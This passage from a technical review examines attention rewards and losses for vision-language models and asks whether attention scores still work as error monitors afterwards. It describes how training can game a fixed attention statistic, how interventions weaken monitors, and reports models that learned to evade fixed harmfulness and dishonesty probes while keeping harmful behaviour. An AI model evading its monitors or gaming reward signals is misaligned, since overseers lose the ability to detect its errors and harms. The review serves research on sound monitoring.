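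The paper argues that caption length can't fully explain the improvement, because it remains when all methods have the same token limit. But the modified model's captions are still much shorter under each limit. A fairer comparison uses different limits to get similar lengths. The original model, cut off at 64 tokens, wrote 49.5 words on average, and 28.0 percent of its captions had a false object. The modified model, with a limit of 128 tokens, wrote 43.7 words on average, with a rate of 21.5 percent. The gap is 6.5 points, compared with 30 points when both models have a limit of 128. Some of the improvement may be real, but most of the 30-point gap is associated with caption length.

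Even these figures are hard to interpret. For the retrained model without the penalty, the share of captions with a false object fell from 26.5 to 22.3 percent when the limit rose from 80 to 128 tokens. If the model always picks its most probable token, a higher limit can only add words to a caption, so the share can't fall. Some other setting must have differed between the runs. Retraining random heads in the same layers brought no improvement, so the choice of heads mattered, but this doesn't show whether retraining the chosen heads made the model more accurate or only made its captions shorter.

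### Whether the score still predicts errors

Boosting attention to certain tokens changes behaviour when those tokens hold information that the task requires and the model underuses, such as an instruction about style or a picture of a game board. The evidence is strongest where answers are short or the researchers checked what the model left out. The boost has to be moderate because it takes attention away from other tokens.

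None of these studies measured whether an attention score predicts errors as well after the intervention as before. This is a serious gap for COMPASS, because its bias raises the context share, which its classifier uses as an input. If a low share raises the classifier's risk estimate, the bias can lower that estimate without improving the text, and the controller then reduces the bias. Sahay and colleagues report the classifier's AUROC only for the answers they collected to build it.

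An intervention can also make a monitor less reliable by correcting the errors the monitor would have caught. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 60 with low attention to the source and 40 with high attention. A monitor that flags low attention catches 60 percent of them. An attention bias then corrects 40 of the low-attention errors and none of the high-attention errors. The model now makes only 60 errors, but the monitor catches at most 20 of them, or a third.

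If a developer applied a method like SpotLight to source text, differences in context share would also become harder to detect. With SpotLight's formula and a target of 0.3, context shares of 0.05 and 0.20 become 0.24 and 0.27. The larger share stays larger within a single head, but the difference shrinks from 0.15 to 0.03, and small disturbances elsewhere in the model could easily reverse the order.

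Sandhu and colleagues' penalty comes closest to a recheck, because it depends on attention in the same heads they had retrained. Adding the penalty after retraining lowered the share of captions with a false object from 26.5 to 23.0 percent, so low attention to the image may still have been a useful warning. But they didn't test a penalty on every object word regardless of attention, which might have done the same.

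Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, reviews 116 works and recommends reporting caption length and supported content alongside CHAIR. Huang also warns that a detector that works on supplied responses may not work during generation, so it needs a test on the text produced after the intervention, including a check for correct statements the intervention removed. For an attention score, that would mean labelling a few hundred answers generated with the bias applied, then recomputing the AUROC and the false-alarm rate.

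## Rewarding attention during training

An attention bias works only while it is switched on, but training can make the change permanent by adjusting the model's parameters until it attends as the developer wants. The studies of attention rewards below all use vision-language models from 2025 or 2026 with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Most of the studies aim to keep the model attending to the image while it reasons in text.

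### From a statistic to a training signal

These studies build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, usually five or eight, and each gets a reward r, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO converts the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Training then makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable.

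The simplest way to train on attention is to add an attention statistic, such as the average share of attention on the image, to the reward. The algorithm treats this number as fixed and reinforces whichever answers scored well. A model can therefore increase its reward by writing differently. For example, attention to the image tends to fall as an answer gets longer, so a shorter answer can have a higher average even if the model processes the image exactly as before.

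The other way is to add an attention loss, a term that training minimises by adjusting the attention weights. In *Perception or Reasoning?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the chain rule to show how this differs from a reward. A reward influences the attention weights only through its effect on the output probabilities, whereas a loss adds a gradient that acts on the weights directly.

Dividing by the standard deviation can give an attention reward more influence than its size suggests. Suppose all four answers to a question are wrong and have image-attention scores of 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 and 0.23. Because all four are wrong, attention alone determines which one training reinforces. The advantages are the same as if the scores had been 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so training strongly reinforces a wrong answer whose score is only slightly higher than the others.

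### Why training is a harder test than observation

An attention score can predict errors because attention usually accompanies the use of evidence. Training on the score rewards anything that raises it, including attention that contributes nothing to the answer.

As an illustration, suppose a score S has two parts:

$$S=G+N$$

Suppose an attention statistic S is the sum of G, the model's real use of the evidence, and N, unrelated attention. If G and N are independent and have equal variance, S has a correlation of 0.71 with G, which would make it a useful monitor. Now suppose training makes N offset G, so that S meets the same target in every answer. Answers that make little use of the evidence get more unrelated attention, and the others get less. S is now constant and can't be used to track G, although G hasn't changed.

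Even if training makes N offset only half of G, the correlation drops to 0.45. If training adds the same amount to N in every answer, the correlation stays at 0.71 and only the threshold needs to change. If training raises G, the answers improve, as the developer wanted. All three outcomes can raise the average score, so the developer can't tell from a rising score which one has occurred.

A reward with a cut-off makes the harmful case more likely. Attention beyond the cut-off adds no reward, so training mainly pushes up the low scores, and unrelated attention may be the easiest way to raise them. The gender-biased classifiers of Pruthi and colleagues are an early example of attention trained to mislead.

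### Paying for attention to the image

Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026), in *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, tested a reward that needs no labelled answers. They trained Gemma 4 E2B and Molmo2-O, two models from 2026 with roughly 5 and 7 billion parameters, on about 2,000 physics problems with diagrams. For each generated token, the method averages the last layer's attention over all heads, lays it over the picture and rescales it so that the darkest patch is 0 and the brightest is 1. The reward is

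$$r=\frac{\sum_{ij}\hat{A}_{ij}F_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}F_{ij}}$$

averaged over the tokens of the answer. Here Â is the rescaled attention at a pixel, and F is 1 for any pixel that isn't nearly white and 0 otherwise. The idea is that blank paper holds no information.

The paper describes this reward as the fraction of attention on the non-white content, but the formula divides by the amount of content rather than by the total attention. If a picture has 100 non-white patches and one of them gets nearly all the attention, the reward is about 0.01. If attention is equally high everywhere except on one white patch, the reward is 1, even though much of the attention may be on other white patches. The rescaling also discards the total attention on the image, as it does in ordinary heat maps.

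The table gives the accuracy on about 1,000 test problems, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Reward | Gemma 4 E2B | Molmo2-O |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.047 | 0.057 |
| Format of the answer | 0.071 ± 0.041 | 0.045 ± 0.007 |
| Format and attention | 0.053 ± 0.044 | 0.045 ± 0.012 |
| Format and accuracy | 0.183 ± 0.033 | 0.085 ± 0.021 |
| Format, accuracy and attention | 0.171 ± 0.012 | 0.097 ± 0.013 |

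The attention reward added nothing without an accuracy reward. When the two were combined, accuracy fell slightly on one model and rose slightly on the other, both within the variation between runs. Lilienthal and colleagues nevertheless describe the attention reward as complementary to the accuracy reward, partly because Molmo2-O improved from 0.108 to 0.135 on questions about spatial relations. Gemma 4 fell from 0.196 to 0.173 on the same type of question.

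The first of two control experiments on Molmo2-O rewarded the model for attending to random patches, fixed for each picture, instead of the mask of non-white pixels. Average accuracy over three benchmarks was 0.114 to 0.121 with random patches and 0.115 with the real mask, so the model is evidently not learning from the content of the mask. The gain on spatial questions is probably not due to better grounding either, since two of the four random masks matched or exceeded it.

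In the second control, they added random noise to the attention map before computing the reward. This lowered average accuracy to between 0.048 and 0.066, compared with 0.107 for a model trained without an attention reward. They conclude that the benefit depends on the model's actual attention. The experiment shows that a noisy reward can seriously reduce accuracy, but it can't establish that rewarding actual attention improves accuracy, and the main comparison didn't show an improvement either.

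The models' low accuracy helps explain the harm. In related training runs, a reward for correctness alone would have distinguished between answers in only 28 percent of groups of eight for Molmo2-O and 39 percent for Gemma 4. In the other groups, an added attention score could largely determine which answers training reinforced. The attention reward did concentrate Molmo2-O's attention, lowering its normalised entropy from 0.773 to 0.683, but its effect on the answers was much less clear.

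### Rewarding attention or rewarding perception

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, had a better reason to expect that rewarding attention to the image during training would help. They found that attention to the image declines as a model reasons. On two benchmarks with visually demanding questions, accuracy peaked partway through the reasoning and then fell by more than 2 points. When they showed the image again at four points during the reasoning, attention to it jumped and final accuracy rose by about 1.5 points.

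It mostly could not. The model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025), and the reward was the share of attention on image tokens, averaged over layers. The table compares this reward with ordinary GRPO and with a perception reward that Tian and colleagues designed.

| Benchmark | GRPO | With attention reward | With perception reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 48.2 | 47.6 | 53.3 |
| LogicVista | 45.5 | 45.8 | 50.9 |
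| Geometry3k | 47.3 | 46.4 | 51.3 |
| MMMU | 56.6 | 57.3 | 60.2 |
| MMStar | 58.9 | 59.4 | 63.0 |
| HallusionBench | 53.2 | 54.8 | 57.4 |
| Average | 51.6 | 51.8 | 56.0 |

The attention reward raised the average score by 0.2 points but lowered two of the three scores for mathematics and logic. Tian and colleagues suggest that this may be because high attention doesn't show that the model uses the image effectively, and because more attention isn't always better. The share of attention on the image normally lies between 0 and 0.3, so training that pushes it up without limit may disrupt what the model has already learned.

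The perception reward tests what the model can get from the image. At 20 random points in the reasoning, the training software inserts a claim about the image, such as "the letter A is at the top vertex of the triangle", and asks the model whether it is true. The model earns a reward for correct judgments only if its final answer is also correct, and judgments at later points count more. Requiring a correct final answer prevents the model from earning the reward with trivially short reasoning.

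GPT-5 wrote the claims and labelled them true or false, so the perception reward uses outside information that the attention reward lacks. This extra data probably isn't the main explanation, though. In a smaller experiment, adding the claims to the training set as ordinary questions raised the average from 49.0 to 49.3, while using them for the perception reward raised it to 51.0.

In the example from Tian and colleagues, the model trained with the perception reward also kept more attention on the image late in its reasoning than a comparable model did. Better perception may therefore increase attention to the image, which could make the attention score useful for monitoring, even though training a model to raise that score does little to improve its perception.

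### Learning from the attention of successful answers

Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Attention Learning*, report much better results with an attention loss. Their method, RAL, sets no target such as "more attention to the image". It lets the correctness of each answer determine whether training should preserve the attention pattern that went with it. To the usual GRPO objective it adds

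$$\mathcal{L}=A_t\,D\left(p_t\,\|\,p_t^{\text{old}}\right)$$

where p is the distribution of a generated token's attention over all earlier tokens, in the last layer and averaged over heads. The label "old" marks the distribution at the time the model wrote the answer, D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and A is the answer's advantage. If the answer was better than average, minimising the loss pulls attention back towards the old pattern. If it was worse, the loss pushes attention away from it.

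The loss has no effect until other updates have moved the attention, because the two distributions start out identical and the gradient of the divergence is zero. After that, it resists changes in attention when the answer was right. For example, if an update lowers a token's attention to a dog in the picture from 0.5 to 0.4, the loss pulls the weight back towards 0.5. If the answer was wrong, the loss tends to push the weight below 0.4, although the formula doesn't take into account whether less attention to the dog would help.

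On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, RAL beat GRPO on 14 of 15 benchmarks of questions about images and videos. Accuracy was 73.3 with RAL and 68.6 with GRPO on V*, which asks about small details in large pictures, and 86.4 with RAL and 81.7 with GRPO on ChartQA, which asks about charts. The exception was Video-MMMU, where RAL scored 48.6 and GRPO scored 49.7. RAL also beat the original model on all 15 benchmarks.

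Some of RAL's advantage over GRPO arises because GRPO lowered the model's scores on eight of the 15 benchmarks, including V* and ChartQA. On those two, RAL beats the original model by 2.6 and 2.4 points, about half its lead over GRPO. If the loss acts as a brake, it may have helped mainly by protecting abilities that GRPO would otherwise have damaged. Li and colleagues tried three strengths for the loss and don't report how much results varied between runs.

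They also trained a version that answers without written reasoning, and it beat GRPO on five of the seven video benchmarks. They take this as evidence that the attention loss is powerful. But they didn't train a GRPO model without reasoning, and their own results suggest that written reasoning can make perception worse, so removing it may explain much of the gain.

A related experiment trained the 7B model to imitate the attention of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. This gave better results on 12 of the 15 benchmarks than imitating only the larger model's output probabilities, with ties on two and a slightly worse result on one. In this experiment the loss does specify where attention should go, and the target pattern comes from a more capable model.

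Yang and colleagues tried RAL's loss on two other models from 2025 and did not get the same results. They trained on different data and compared attention only within the image, so their test isn't an exact replication. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 54.6 |
| GRPO | 46.5 | 57.0 |
| GRPO with RAL's loss | 46.1 | 57.3 |
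| GRPO with GRAD | 49.4 | 59.5 |

RAL's loss performed about as well as plain GRPO. Yang and colleagues suggest that RAL's loss can penalise good perception, because a model may attend to the right part of the image but then reason badly and give a wrong answer.

The paper's own method, GRAD, takes the best of the eight answers to a question and pulls the image attention of the below-average answers towards that answer's pattern. It never pushes attention away from anything. GRAD beat GRPO by 2.9 and 2.5 points. In a version that also matched attention to text, copying the best answer's attention gave an average of 47.9 on the smaller model, while copying a random answer's gave 45.5, which is worse than using no attention loss. This is reasonable evidence that a successful answer's attention contains useful information, although each figure comes from a single run. The method is also sensitive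 to its settings, since making the loss five times weaker or stronger lowered the score by about 2 points.

Yang and colleagues also measured perception without using attention. They gave the model a stronger model's description of the image and counted how many of the first model's errors this corrected. The share of errors fixable this way fell on five of the seven benchmarks after training with GRAD, compared with two after plain GRPO. This measure is more informative than a sharper heat map because the training objective doesn't directly raise or lower it.

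### Paying only for correct answers

A reward for correct answers can reinforce poor grounding. In *GRIT*, Cho, Bae and colleagues (2026) checked the reasoning behind Qwen2.5-VL-7B's correct answers for misread details. In one case, the model correctly named health care as the largest industry in a chart but misread the percentage for every industry. Such errors occurred in 35.3 percent of correct answers to questions that required multi-step reasoning about text-heavy images, and in 4.7 to 14.0 percent for three other kinds of question. Ordinary GRPO reinforces these misreadings along with everything else in a correct answer.

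In the original model, tokens with misread details attended less to the image than normal tokens did, and their attention to it was more spread out. Cho and colleagues measured this in five heads, which they chose for attending strongly to the image and shifting to different regions from token to token. GRIT uses this difference in two ways.

1. Gradient masking: within each correct answer, it takes the half of the tokens with the least attention on the image, then the half of those with the highest entropy. Training gives these tokens, about a quarter of the total, no credit for the right answer. Punctuation, mathematical operators and formatting always keep their credit.
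2. Attention reward: each correct answer gets a bonus that grows with its average attention on the image and shrinks with the entropy of that attention. Wrong answers get no bonus.

The bonus depends on how an answer compares with the others in its group, so the model gains nothing by raising attention equally in all of them. Wrong answers earn nothing, so high attention can't make up for a mistake the way it could in the example with four wrong answers. But the bonus may still favour shorter answers among the correct ones.

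Trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the 7B model scored 19.6 percent on OCR-Reasoning, a benchmark of questions about images with text. Adding gradient masking raised the score to 24.0, and adding the attention reward as well raised it to 25.5. On a benchmark that Cho and colleagues made, the scores were 64.7, 74.9 and 77.7. The attention reward thus added 1.5 and 2.8 points, much less than the 4.4 and 10.2 points from masking.

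Masking random tokens gave no improvement, so attention must have helped pick out tokens that training should ignore. Cho and colleagues also masked the opposite set of tokens, which lowered both scores. That comparison is less informative because the opposite set is about three times as large, so masking it removes much more of the training signal.

Restricting the bonus to correct answers can't fully explain GRIT's gain. Tian and colleagues replaced their perception reward with an attention reward and kept the rest of their setup unchanged, so the attention reward was presumably also restricted to correct answers, yet it produced almost no gain. One reason may be that they averaged attention over all layers, whereas GRIT uses five selected heads.

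### Paying for attention where the image matters

*Faithful-MR1* (2026) goes further by testing which words in an answer depend on the image. Its reward works as follows.

1. The model writes an answer with the full picture.
2. The software hides the regions relevant to the question, runs the same answer through the model again and measures how much each next-token probability distribution changes. A large change marks a token that depends on the hidden regions.
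3. It divides the average image attention at these tokens by the average at all other tokens.
4. If the ratio is above 2 and the answer is correct, the answer earns a bonus.

An earlier stage of training uses an attention loss instead. It adds a special token before the reasoning and trains that token to put 80 percent of its attention on relevant regions, which another model has marked with boxes.

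On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the first stage raised the average over seven benchmarks from 48.6 to 49.2, and the reward raised it to 51.3. Both the first stage and the reward must be applied lightly. On the 3B model, *Faithful-MR1* measured how consistently the model solved ten visual variants of the same problem. A small weight on the reward improved this score by 1.6 points, but a weight ten times as large lowered it below its level without the attention reward.

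Hiding part of the image is a causal test, so this design has a better basis than a reward for attention in general. But the test only selects the tokens, and the bonus still depends on attention. Suppose the image gets 0.10 of the attention at the tokens that depend on it and 0.06 at the others. The ratio is 1.67, too low for the bonus. If training lowers the 0.06 to 0.04, the ratio rises to 2.5 and the answer gets the bonus, even though the tokens that depend on the image give it no more attention than before. The fixed cut-off also creates the kind of pressure described in the illustration, since raising the ratio further doesn't increase the bonus.

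*Faithful-MR1* also includes a check that doesn't rely on attention. Gemini 3 Flash listed the visual facts needed for each of 788 geometry and mathematics problems, then judged whether the model stated each fact correctly and whether it used the fact in its solution. Of the facts the model stated correctly, it used 63.3 percent before training and 66.7 percent after. The paper presents this increase as more faithful use of the image.

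However, the trained model also stated fewer facts correctly, 61.3 percent instead of 65.2. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all facts that the model both stated correctly and used, which was about 41 percent before and after training. Accuracy on these problems still rose from 26.5 to 45.1 percent, so most of that improvement must have come from something other than using more of the visual facts, such as better reasoning about the facts the model already used.

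### What happens to the monitor

None of these studies reports retesting whether its attention score detects failures after training. Cho and colleagues came closest by comparing attention on misread and normal tokens, but they did this in the original model. Repeating the comparison after training with GRIT would show whether attention on the two kinds of token still differs.

Tying the attention reward to correct answers could even improve a monitor, though the result is hard to predict. If a model has some internal sign of which answers will be right, the reward could teach it to attend more to the image in those answers, which would widen the attention gap between right and wrong answers. If it has no such sign, attention would rise in both. A monitor meant to catch misread details within right answers is at greater risk, because a bonus for the whole answer rewards extra attention at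 any token, including those where the model misreads a detail.

The closest evidence comes from training on hidden states. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes for harmfulness and dishonesty as the training signal for three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each training step moved the hidden states towards the side of the probe's boundary classed as harmless or honest, while a penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary requests.

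When the probe stayed fixed, the models learned to evade it. Their hidden states crossed the probe's boundary, but much of the harmful behaviour remained. When the researchers kept updating the probe as the model changed, harmful answers became much rarer and honesty improved. The models rarely refused harmful requests and often reinterpreted them instead. For example, one model answered a question about how to make a bomb with a recipe for chicken fajitas, explaining that "bomb" can describe a delicious dish.

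After this training, a newly fitted probe detected harmfulness or dishonesty about as well as one fitted to the original model. The hidden states still contained these concepts, and the paper concludes that training on internal signals does not necessarily destroy the ability to monitor them.

This may not carry over to attention. Most attention statistics, such as entropy and context share, are fixed formulas that cannot be refitted, so they resemble the fixed probe that the models evaded. A classifier such as Lookback Lens could be refitted, but only with new labelled answers from the trained model, and only if the attention weights still contain the information.

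Hidden states are more likely than attention weights to remain informative after training. A model needs some representation of harmfulness to avoid harmful answers, and that representation has to be in its hidden states. Its attention weights don't have to reflect how it uses evidence. As the work on identifiability showed, many different attention weights can produce the same output, and information from the image can reach the answer through other tokens. Training can therefore change an attention statistic while barely changing the behaviour it is supposed to measure.
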